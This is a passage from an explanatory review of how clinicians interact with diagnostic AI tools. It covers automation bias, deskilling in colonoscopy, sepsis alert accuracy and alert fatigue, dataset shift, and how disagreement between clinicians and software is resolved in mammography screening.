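This was a simplified treatment game, and real doctors would know more about their patients and would probably have heard how well the AI had performed elsewhere. The belief that a useless drug works also has little to do with AI. People commonly overrate a treatment when most patients would have recovered anyway, and the physicians rated the useless drug 47 even for patients the AI had labelled poor candidates.

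### Is it automation bias or just bad advice?

Vinas and colleagues had run the same task a year earlier with ordinary internet users. The labels were also wrong in that study, but the instructions did not say they came from an AI. The results were much the same, so it is unclear whether attributing the labels to an AI makes any difference.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to the term "automation bias", arguing that bad information misleads doctors whatever its source. Doctors also make worse decisions when a laboratory report is wrong, but nobody would call that a bias towards laboratories.

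The objection applies with some force to Qazi and colleagues' trial, in which one group received good advice and the other received partly bad advice. The difference between the groups' results reflects both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice, which the trial cannot separate. It also cannot show whether the same errors from a colleague would have done less harm.

To settle the matter, a trial would need two more groups, one with no advice and one with the same wrong advice from a human. Suppose doctors score 80% with no advice, 73% with wrong advice from a colleague and 65% with the same advice from an AI. Wrong advice would then lower scores by seven percentage points whoever gave it, and getting it from an AI would lower them by another eight. If doctors scored 73% with wrong advice from either source, the objection would be right.

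Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, had already made half of this comparison. They showed 138 radiologists and 127 emergency and internal medicine doctors eight chest X-rays, each with a written diagnosis, two of which were wrong. Human experts had written all the diagnoses, but some participants were told that they came from an AI and others that they came from an experienced radiologist.

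Wrong advice made both groups of doctors much less accurate, and its supposed source made no significant difference. The radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it about as often. Their lower trust did not reduce their reliance, which suggests that asking doctors what they think of a tool is a poor way to judge its influence.

Gaube and colleagues report that 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors answered incorrectly in both cases where the advice was wrong, but the study had no group without advice, so some of those doctors might have made the same errors on their own. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a study of trainees in breast imaging, has a similar problem. It counts an answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion, even if the trainee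 would have made the same mistake alone.

None of the experiments made both comparisons:

| Experiment | Compared with no advice | Compared with the same advice from another source |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | No | No |
| Aneurysm study | Yes | No |
| Gaube and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Qazi and colleagues | No | No |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Vinas and colleagues | No | No |

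Good evidence shows that wrong advice from a tool can lead clinicians to abandon correct diagnoses, but the evidence that they are more easily misled by machines than by people is weak. However, Gaube and colleagues could not have detected every kind of automation bias, because their participants saw only eight cases from an unfamiliar system. If vigilance fades only after months of correct output, as it may have at the American hospitals where radiologists came to reject fewer flags, a short experiment will miss it.

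A diagnostic tool's bad advice can do more damage than a colleague's. Gaube et al. point out that doctors usually ask a colleague only after looking at the case themselves. A tool may offer its answer on every case before the doctor has begun. A colleague's mistake also tends to affect one patient, while a flaw in a tool can affect every similar patient at every hospital that uses it.

### Colonoscopy without the software

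Clinicians need their own skill to catch a tool's errors, but using the tool might erode that skill. This is usually called deskilling, the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after a tool has taken over part of it.

The best-known evidence comes from a Polish study that Budzyń and colleagues published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like one. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their patients in whom they find at least one adenoma. It is a standard measure of quality because patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

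Four Polish centres introduced such software but continued to do some colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared the unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. The 19 experienced endoscopists who performed them found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The fall of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

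If the software caused the fall, doctors missed adenomas in about 60 of every 1,000 patients they examined without it. But *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the study was not randomised and covered short periods in a single country. The detection rate could have changed because of the season, a wider trend or a different mix of patients. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences between patients (odds ratio 0.69), but they had no centres without the software for comparison over the same months.

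It is also unclear whether the endoscopists had lost any ability. Three months is a short time in which to forget how to recognise an adenoma after years of practice. They may have got used to waiting for the box to appear, and so looked less carefully without it. That would harm patients just as much, but it should be easier to reverse.

Pedersen and colleagues tested this more directly in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without the software, then with it, and then without it again. Before the trial, six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and the other seven between 100 and 1,000. The trial counted patients in whom the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm, because the Norwegian registry records this without waiting for a laboratory result.

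| | Before | With the software | After removal | Odds ratio, after against before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

Neither group became significantly worse. For the experienced endoscopists, the interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but a smaller fall is still possible. Six of the 13 did worse at the end than at the beginning and five did better, which is roughly what chance would produce.

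Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients when they did their unaided examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Deskilling might therefore wear off once doctors stop using the software. This fits the idea that the Polish doctors had changed their habits rather than lost an ability.

The results can be reconciled in other ways. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more growths with the software than without it, so they may have relied on it too little to lose much skill. The Norwegian measure also excludes growths under 5 mm, which are the easiest to overlook. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their final phase came on average 17 months after their first, so ordinary practice could have hidden a loss. Some of them did very few examinations in that phase,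 and one did only 14.

In a third study, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and found that their unaided detection rates did not fall after the software was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues note that this study has the same problem, because three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons.

This evidence gives a hospital reason to monitor unaided detection rates, but not to assume its doctors are losing their skill. A better test would randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without the software over the same months, then measure how both groups perform without it, immediately and some time later.

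### Skills that trainees never acquire

The endoscopists in Poland had learned their skills before the software arrived, but doctors who train with such tools from the start may never acquire them. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, calls this "never-skilling". An experienced radiologist has seen thousands of normal and abnormal scans and can sense when something looks wrong. If software does the difficult part from the beginning, a trainee gets fewer chances to struggle with a hard case, make a mistake and find out why.

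A hospital can notice that a doctor has lost a skill by comparing her results with her past records, but it has no such baseline for a trainee who never gained the skill. The trainee's results with the software may look excellent, and the gap appears only when she works without it or when the software makes an error that an older colleague would have caught.

Whether a tool teaches or replaces a skill may depend on what trainees do after seeing its output. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) examined why radiology residents revised their readings of mammograms. When residents changed the category, the reasons were split fairly evenly between the AI drawing attention to something they had overlooked and their trusting the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. A resident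 who looks again at an overlooked spot may recognise the next one unaided, but one who is only reassured has probably learned nothing about mammograms.

Students also seem to find it hard to tell whether AI has helped them, even when they know it has influenced them. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, had 185 second-year medical students rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students, mostly those who had started out weakest, and worsened for 26. Both groups reported more influence from the chatbot than did students whose accuracy stayed the same.

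In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced endoscopists found more growths while the software was on. After it was removed, any improvement over their earlier performance was too small to rule out chance, so it isn't clear that they learned anything from using it.

Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful result in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*. Endoscopists who had trained with detection software scored better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally. Perhaps the boxes on the screen had taught them what to look for. But the comparison involved only six endoscopists, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference. A convincing study would randomly assign many more trainees to one kind of training or the other, then test all of them with the software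 switched off.

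## False alarms, model changes and outages

Clinicians can also stop relying on a tool without disputing any particular diagnosis. They may stop reading its alerts because so many are false. The mix of patients may change until the tool no longer works as it did, or the software may go down. Sepsis warning systems illustrate all three problems well because they monitor every patient for a condition that few have.

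### Why most alerts are wrong

Suppose software checks 10,000 patients for a condition that 2% of them have, with sensitivity and specificity both 85%. It flags 170 of the 200 patients with the condition. It also flags 15% of the other 9,800, which is 1,470 people. Only 170 of its 1,640 alerts are correct, or about one in ten. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

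The first four rows below differ only in prevalence. The last two return to a prevalence of 2% but change the threshold, the score at which the software raises an alert. Their sensitivities and specificities are invented but show a typical trade-off.

| Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 85% | 85 | 1,485 | 5% |
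| 2% | 85% | 85% | 170 | 1,470 | 10% |
| 10% | 85% | 85% | 850 | 1,350 | 39% |
| 30% | 85% | 85% | 2,550 | 1,050 | 71% |
| 2%, higher threshold | 60% | 96% | 120 | 392 | 23% |
| 2%, lower threshold | 95% | 65% | 190 | 3,430 | 5% |

Raising the threshold removes 1,078 false alerts but misses another 50 patients. Whether that is a good trade depends on how dangerous a missed case is and how much work each alert causes.

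The prevalence of sepsis depends on which patients the hospital tests. Bayesian Health (2026), a company that sells a sepsis monitor, puts it at 2% to 4% among all acute patients but 20% to 40% among those whom a clinician already suspects of having sepsis. A test used only on suspected patients will therefore have far fewer false alarms than an equally accurate one that monitors every patient, but it will miss patients with sepsis whom nobody suspects.

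### Ignoring alerts

If each of the 1,640 alerts takes ten minutes to check, staff will spend 273 hours on them, or about an hour and a half for each true case. That could be well worth it for a deadly condition. But if doctors had already suspected 120 of the 170 true cases, the alerts would find only 50 new ones, at about five and a half hours each. A nurse with other sick patients might then do more good by looking after them than by checking alerts.

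So ignoring most alerts can be reasonable, but staff who do so will also miss most of the true cases. If they check one alert in ten at random, they miss 153 of the 170 true cases, including about 45 of the 50 that nobody suspected.

People seem to behave somewhat like this. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton interrupted participants with alarms during a task. About nine in ten matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, answering roughly half if half were true. Most of the rest answered all the alarms or none.

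Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% are true, answering all of them is the right response 75% of the time, but answering a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Matching makes sense only if a quick look helps people pick out the true alarms, as it may for a nurse who knows the patient. A doctor who closes the message without reading it cannot pick them out.

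Most of the hospital evidence concerns warnings about prescriptions, not diagnoses. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a 2025 review, cites a median override rate of 87%, with a range of 49% to 96%, for warnings that two drugs may interact. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how false alerts can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also miss true alerts, a problem usually called alert fatigue.

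However, a high override rate does not prove that clinicians are fatigued. The 2025 review describes a hospital that averaged 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which were clinically insignificant. A doctor there who overrode 87 of every 100 alerts would have overridden too few, and her override rate, like an agreement rate, would not show whether she had chosen the right ones. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) similarly notes that an override can be a justified response to a duplicate message or a known exception. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly inferred fatigue from overrides and response times, assuming that tired clinicians dismiss alerts without considering them.

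Slightly more direct evidence comes from a British study by Slight and colleagues, summarised in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026). Nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those who received fewer than ten. But the study collected data at only one point in time, and nurses on the busiest wards may get more alerts and also have less time for each.

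The obvious remedy is to send fewer alerts. The hospital with 48 alerts per admission withdrew and redesigned its system, which cut the volume by 75% and made clinicians more willing to accept the rest. Choosing which alerts to drop is harder, because physicians disagree about which are safe to remove, according to *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support*, a 2024 review. The review also describes a program that predicted with 91% to 96% accuracy which alerts doctors would override. A hospital could use such a program to hide those alerts, but it would also hide correct alerts that doctors wrongly dismiss.

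### The Epic Sepsis Model and TREWS

Epic Systems, which makes electronic patient records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it independently in 2021 at the University of Michigan's hospital. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review, gives their main results. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis (a sensitivity of 33%), and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis (its positive predictive value). Its specificity was 83%.

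Results varied between hospitals. Such models are often measured by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than one without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The Michigan team found an AUROC of 0.63, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across outside tests.

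Like Sepsis Watch, the model used inputs that partly reflected doctors' own suspicions, in this case antibiotics. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that the model identified high-risk patients 87% of the time, but only 63% before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The commentary does not define these percentages, but they look like AUROCs. If so, the model was hardly better than chance when a warning would have been most useful. The commentary also reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

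Clinicians responded very differently to TREWS, a system from Johns Hopkins University that Bayesian Health now sells. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022) reports that over two years at five hospitals, the system raised 31,591 alerts across 469,419 patient stays. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, 73% within three hours. The system caught 82% of sepsis cases, and clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. At one hospital, following clinicians' feedback, the developers changed the system to alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction, giving up some early warning to avoid false alarms.

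The 2026 commentary argues that TREWS did better largely because its developers involved nurses and doctors from the start. That is plausible, but clinicians also had a simpler reason to answer TREWS alerts, which were correct about three times as often as Epic's. This comparison is rough because the clinicians who confirmed the TREWS alerts judged them after seeing them and may have accepted some false ones.

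The best-known result about TREWS comes from 6,877 patients with sepsis. Those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were less likely to die in hospital than those whose alert was confirmed later or not at all. After adjustment for differences between the patients, their death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%.

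Bayesian Health describes this as an 18% lower risk of death "when clinicians act on" its alerts in time. But nobody assigned clinicians to respond quickly or slowly. They may have been slower with patients whose symptoms were confusing, or on understaffed wards where all care was slower, and those patients might have died more often with any warning system. The study also compared fast with slow responses to TREWS and did not compare hospitals with and without it, so it supports answering the alerts promptly more than it supports buying the system.

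*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only three of 11 studies of sepsis alerts measured what happened in real care. One of the three was a randomised trial of a different system in Thailand. In that trial, 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% of those given usual care.

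### The two products since then

Epic released a second version in November 2022, which each hospital can train on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient stays at four American health systems. To compare them fairly, the team set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

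| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Threshold (0 to 100) | Specificity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site, but most flagged patients still did not have sepsis. MetroHealth had the highest specificity but a lower share of correct flags than Oregon, because sepsis was less common at MetroHealth. A hospital also cannot simply copy another's settings. Michigan, for example, would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases with Emory's threshold of 37.

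These figures count each patient once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. If every score above the threshold counted as an alert, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones much more accurate. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one.

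TREWS received FDA clearance on 30 April 2026. MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health’s Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026) calls it the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to receive clearance, and notes that many sepsis tools have run without FDA review. Healthcare Dive lists the Cleveland Clinic among the users of TREWS.

The evidence behind the clearance was less impressive than the 2022 figures. According to the FDA (2026), the device flagged 185 of 233 patient stays with sepsis (79.4%) and did not flag 89.5% of stays without sepsis. The lower end of the confidence interval for the 79.4% figure was 74.2%, below the study's target of 80%. The FDA cleared the device anyway, citing its overall performance. Only 221 of its 1,895 flags (11.7%) were correct.

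That is far below the 38% that clinicians had confirmed, though the two figures measure different things. In the FDA study, physicians judged the cases afterwards, and a flag counted as correct only if it came within 24 hours of the onset of sepsis. One patient could also have several false flags. Counted by patient, about one in five flagged stays involved sepsis (185 of 969).

In September 2026, Bayesian Health announced that Medicare had approved an extra payment for the device. As with mammography software, wider use after such a payment would not be good evidence that the device helps patients.

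### When the patients or the equipment change

A tool can also become unreliable at a hospital where it used to work. Its developers fit it to data from past patients, so its accuracy may fall if new patients are different. This is called dataset shift.

The University of Michigan's hospital had to switch off the Epic model in April 2020. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, so the model was raising spurious alerts. The software was the same, but a fever was now much more likely to mean COVID-19.

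The problem extended beyond Michigan. A study of 24 American hospitals by Wong and colleagues found that daily alerts from the model rose by 43% in the first weeks of the pandemic while patient numbers fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. Some of the extra alerts may have been justified, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker.

A modest loss of specificity is enough to cause such an increase in alerts. In the opening example, if specificity fell from 85% to 67%, the number of alerts would rise from 1,640 to 3,404, and only one in 20 would be correct.

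New equipment can have the same effect. Suppose a hospital buys a blood analyser that gives slightly lower readings for lactate, a substance that often rises in sepsis. Doctors would hardly notice the difference, but some patients who would once have triggered an alert would now fall just below the threshold. Nobody is likely to complain about getting fewer alerts, so this fault could last much longer than one that causes many false alerts. The maker of TREWS tested for such problems by simulating measurement variation and missing data, but these simulations could only include changes that somebody had thought of.

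Hospitals can watch for both kinds of fault by tracking the number of alerts per 100 patients and checking a sample of patients who were not flagged. A sudden change in the alert rate is a reason to investigate, though it could also mean that more patients have sepsis.

### Updates and outages

An update can immediately make a tool better or worse, while clinicians' trust still reflects the old version. When the four health systems moved to Epic's second version, the only change to the workflow was the model that triggered the alerts. Suppose a nurse had seen 100 alerts from the old version, ten of them correct, and then 20 from the new one, five of them correct. If she pooled them, she would estimate the tool's reliability at 15 in 120, or 12.5%, when it was now about 25%. If she knew about the update, she could give the old alerts less weight. An update that made the tool worse would be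 more dangerous, because she would keep accepting its alerts out of habit.

Regulation partly limits such changes. A manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a plan for specified future changes, which it can then make without a new review. The FDA database lists no such plan for TREWS, so a significant change to its algorithm would probably need a new clearance. But hospitals can also introduce faults when they set up their own alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a reminder to check the home medicines of patients being admitted, which also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record.

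During an outage, clinicians lose the tool altogether. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully et al., 2025) reports disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals it examined.

When all the systems fail, staff know that they must work without them. A failure of the sepsis monitor alone is more dangerous because staff can mistake the lack of alerts for a lack of sepsis. The same confusion is possible while the software is running. The second version of Epic's sepsis software cannot give reliable scores in a patient's first hour without a blood count. At the four health systems, 10% to 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria for it before they had a reliable score. Displaying "no score yet" would be safer than leaving the screen blank.

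The harm from an outage depends on what the hospital stopped doing when it adopted the tool. Duke kept its doctors' own checks alongside Sepsis Watch, but a hospital that had dropped its nurses' routine checks would have no backup, and any deskilling would make this worse. Ideally, Wong and colleagues would have run both versions of the Epic model without showing anyone the alerts, but they could not because the hospitals depended on the alerts for clinical care, even though most of the alerts were wrong.

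Before an outage happens, a hospital can find out how much it depends on automated alerts by hiding them from the staff of one ward for a day. A separate team would have to watch the hidden alerts and step in if the staff missed a patient.

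## What happens when clinician and tool disagree

When a tool contradicts a clinician, someone has to work out which of them is right. The clinician may review the case again herself, or colleagues whose job is to settle such cases may do it. This takes time, so a hospital benefits from the disagreement only if the second review improves enough diagnoses to justify the time spent.

### Three departments in one hospital

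In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) describe in detail how individual doctors deal with disagreement. Over ten months from January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours observing 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital. They took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses and carried out 33 interviews.

Three departments each had their own tool. One circled possible nodules, small growths that may be cancer, on lung CT scans. Another marked suspicious spots on mammograms. The third estimated a child's "bone age" from a hand X-ray, which helps doctors decide whether to treat slow growth with hormones. In all three departments, the radiologist made her own diagnosis before looking at the tool's result.

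In most of the cases the researchers saw, the software's result differed from the radiologist's diagnosis. With lung and breast images, this was usually because the software had marked something that the radiologist had not. Radiologists were pleased when the result matched their diagnosis, but a different result made them less sure of it than they had been before.

The tools added evidence but also doubt, partly because they gave only a mark or a number, whereas a colleague who disagrees can explain what she saw. One breast radiologist could not tell why the software had marked some specks of calcium and not others that looked identical to her. Radiologists also ask colleagues only about difficult cases, but the tools produced a result for every case and so raised doubts about diagnoses that had seemed easy. *Diagnostic Doubt and Artificial Intelligence* (Lebovitz, 2019), an earlier paper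 from the same fieldwork, describes how routine decisions became non-routine in this way.

Only the lung radiologists regularly used the software's results in their diagnoses. When it circled a spot they had passed over, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and compared the spot with earlier scans. One radiologist rejected one of three unexpected circles and added the other two to his report. Another dismissed two circles after recognising normal bone. These checks took extra time but left the radiologists more confident, even when they overrode the tool. When the software failed one afternoon, a radiologist messaged and then phoned a technician to get the result, and reluctantly finished her report without it.

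The breast radiologists each read mammograms from more than 100 patients a day, with less than three minutes per patient. They glanced at the software's marks and usually dismissed them. "It's not worth my time to evaluate it," one said. They also weren't reassured when the software left a worrying spot unmarked, because they did not feel they could cancel a biopsy on that basis. One radiologist called a woman back for more images because of a spot the software had not marked, and a colleague then judged the spot benign. Following the software might have spared her a visit, though only long-term follow-up could confirm that the spot was harmless.

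Radiologists who assessed bone age had one X-ray and a textbook with a standard image for each year of age. The tool gave answers such as "11 years 8 months", more precise than any they could produce themselves. One radiologist put a boy's bone age between 8 and 9, and the tool put it close to 10. She rechecked the same X-ray and textbook, found nothing new, and kept her answer.

The bone ages roughly matched in only about a third of cases at this hospital, but some of the disagreements may not have mattered, because a difference of several months can leave the diagnosis unchanged. Doctors mainly want to know whether a child's development is normal for their age, and in published tests the tool matched radiologists on that question more than 95% of the time.

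Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that the lung radiologists made the effort because the tool found nodules they knew they could miss, and because a CT scan gave them plenty to check the tool's findings against. The bone-age readers had little else to look at, and the breast radiologists had hardly any time. These explanations are plausible, but the three departments differed in all of these ways, so the study cannot show which difference mattered most.

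The researchers call the lung radiologists "engaged" and regard the other two departments as close to automation, because the doctors there mostly accepted or ignored results without reflection. That description fits a doctor who accepts every result, but one who ignores the tool is making the diagnosis alone. The breast radiologists may also have been right to dismiss the marks, since they had years of experience with false ones. The study did not measure accuracy, so it does not show whether the lung radiologists' patients did any better because of the checking.

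Anichini, Natali and Cabitza (2024) spent 18 months observing and interviewing radiologists for *Invisible to Machines*. They argue that deciding whether the software is right is a form of "invisible" work. A manager who counts only finished reports would see that radiologists slowed down after the hospital bought a tool, but not why.

### Cardiologists and stress tests

In a stress echocardiogram, a cardiologist uses ultrasound to watch the heart before and during exercise, or after a drug with a similar effect. If part of the heart wall moves poorly under stress, the arteries that supply it may be narrowed. Mahdavi, White and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, compared cardiologists' readings with those of a program called EchoGo Pro for 854 patients in a British trial.

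The program rejected 222 of the scans (26%) because of poor image quality, while the cardiologists found only ten inconclusive. Both gave a verdict on 625 patients:

| | Program: high risk | Program: low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist: signs of disease | 38 | 77 |
| Cardiologist: no signs of disease | 36 | 474 |

The program and the cardiologists agreed on 512 patients, which is 60% of the full group and 82% of those with two verdicts. Mahdavi and colleagues call the overall agreement substantial, but most of it comes from patients whom both judged healthy. If the same number of high-risk ratings had been assigned at random, the program would still have agreed with the cardiologists about 74% of the time. The program gave a high-risk rating to only a third of the 115 patients in whom the cardiologists saw signs of disease.

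Disagreement was more common among patients already known to have coronary artery disease (28%) than among other patients (16%). The program analyses only the images, whereas a cardiologist also knows the patient's history. Knowing the history could make the cardiologist more accurate, or it could lead her to see disease because she expects it. The comparison does not include the patients' true diagnoses, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

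It also does not record what the cardiologists did about the 113 disagreements. In a survey about AI tools in general, Mahdavi and colleagues asked a separate group of 61 British consultants how confident they would need to be in their own diagnosis to take no further action when a tool contradicted it. The average was 69% if they had diagnosed coronary disease and the tool had not, and 65% if the tool had diagnosed it and they had not. In the first situation, the confidence they required rose by about eight percentage points for each step up a five-point scale of confidence in AI.

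If they were less sure than that, most said they would order more tests. Others would ask a colleague or go back through the patient's records, and few would do nothing.

These are statements about imaginary cases, and the experiment by Gaube and colleagues showed that doctors' opinions of a tool can be a poor guide to whether they follow it. If cardiologists act as they say, though, disagreement will be expensive. Britain carries out about 61,000 of these heart scans a year, and at the trial's rate of 13%, about 8,000 would end in disagreement. Mahdavi and colleagues estimate that 610 unnecessary investigations would cost about £1.4 million, so investigating all 8,000 patients would cost roughly £18 million. Some of that money would be well spent, because some of the patients whom only the program rated as high risk may have had the disease.

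### Double reading and arbitration

Breast screening programmes plan for disagreement because they expect two human readers to differ, whereas a cardiologist who wants a second opinion has to arrange one. In Britain, women aged 50 to 70 have a mammogram every three years, and two readers, who may be radiologists or specially trained radiographers, each decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Some centres send a case to arbitration only if the readers disagree, and others do so whenever either reader wants a recall. In Germany, a single suspicious reading leads to a consensus conference, where both readers and a head radiologist discuss the case. Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement would similarly require a second physician elsewhere in medicine whenever an autonomous tool contradicts the first.

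The two readings are not always independent. At four of the five British screening services that Kelly, Wilson and colleagues studied in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), the second reader could see the first reader's decision.

Two readers find more cancers than one but also raise more false alarms, many of which arbitration removes. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, measured the effect with records from two London centres. If the centres had recalled every woman flagged by either human reader, they would have recalled 8.7% of those without cancer. Arbitration reduced this to 3.5%. The arbiters also turned away 26 of the 352 women whose cancers the original screening had found.

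Most breast screening results are normal, but under double reading two people check every scan. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, point out that this effectively doubles the human labour. Britain has about 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, so replacing one of the readers with software is attractive. A programme can also keep both readers and add the software as a third.

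### Software as an extra reader or a replacement

Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, tested the second option on 15,356 women in Germany. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result. A mammogram went to the consensus conference if either radiologist found it suspicious or the software gave it the highest risk score.

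| | Two radiologists | Two radiologists and software |
|---|---|---|
| Cases discussed at the conference | 1,403 | 2,264 |
| Women recalled | 689 | 838 |
| Cancers found | 105 | 115 |

The software found ten more cancers but led to 861 more discussions and 149 more recalls, or about 86 discussions and 15 recalls for each extra cancer. Nine of the ten were invasive, all of a type that tends to grow slowly. The software missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, including four of an aggressive type called triple-negative, so it would have been a poor substitute for both radiologists.

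The Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD looked at replacing radiologists with software. Two radiologists and the software assessed the same mammograms, and any case flagged by at least one of them went to a consensus discussion. The researchers could then work out which cancers each combination of readers would have found. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, one radiologist with the software found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%), with 4% fewer recalls. The software alone found 2% fewer cancers than two radiologists, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These results are encouraging, particularly because the cases the software flagged had to be upheld in a human discussion. But both radiologists read every mammogram, so the trial could not show how a radiologist would behave if she knew the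 software was the only other reader.

MASAI, another Swedish trial, used software to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram. It randomly assigned 105,915 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could also see the software's marks.

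Screening with the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and required 44% less screen reading. False alarms did not rise significantly. The evidence was weaker in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. The rates then were 6.1 and 5.1, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

Finding more cancers at screening is useful only if it prevents harm later. One sign of this would be fewer interval cancers, which are found between screenings. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, reports that interval cancers were 12% less common in the MASAI trial group screened with software. The trial's design could show that screening with software was no worse on this measure, but the 12% reduction could be due to chance.

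MASAI saved so much work partly because its software did not count as a reader. A second radiologist read the case if the software gave it a high score, but disagreement between a radiologist and the software did not automatically send the case to arbitration. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combines these two trials with a Korean study into a single estimate of the effect on cancer detection, but advises readers not to use it because the three studies were designed to answer different questions.

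### An alert after the radiologist has decided

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a German study of software that alerts clinicians only when its assessment differs from theirs. The study covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Vara supplied the software and employed some of the researchers.

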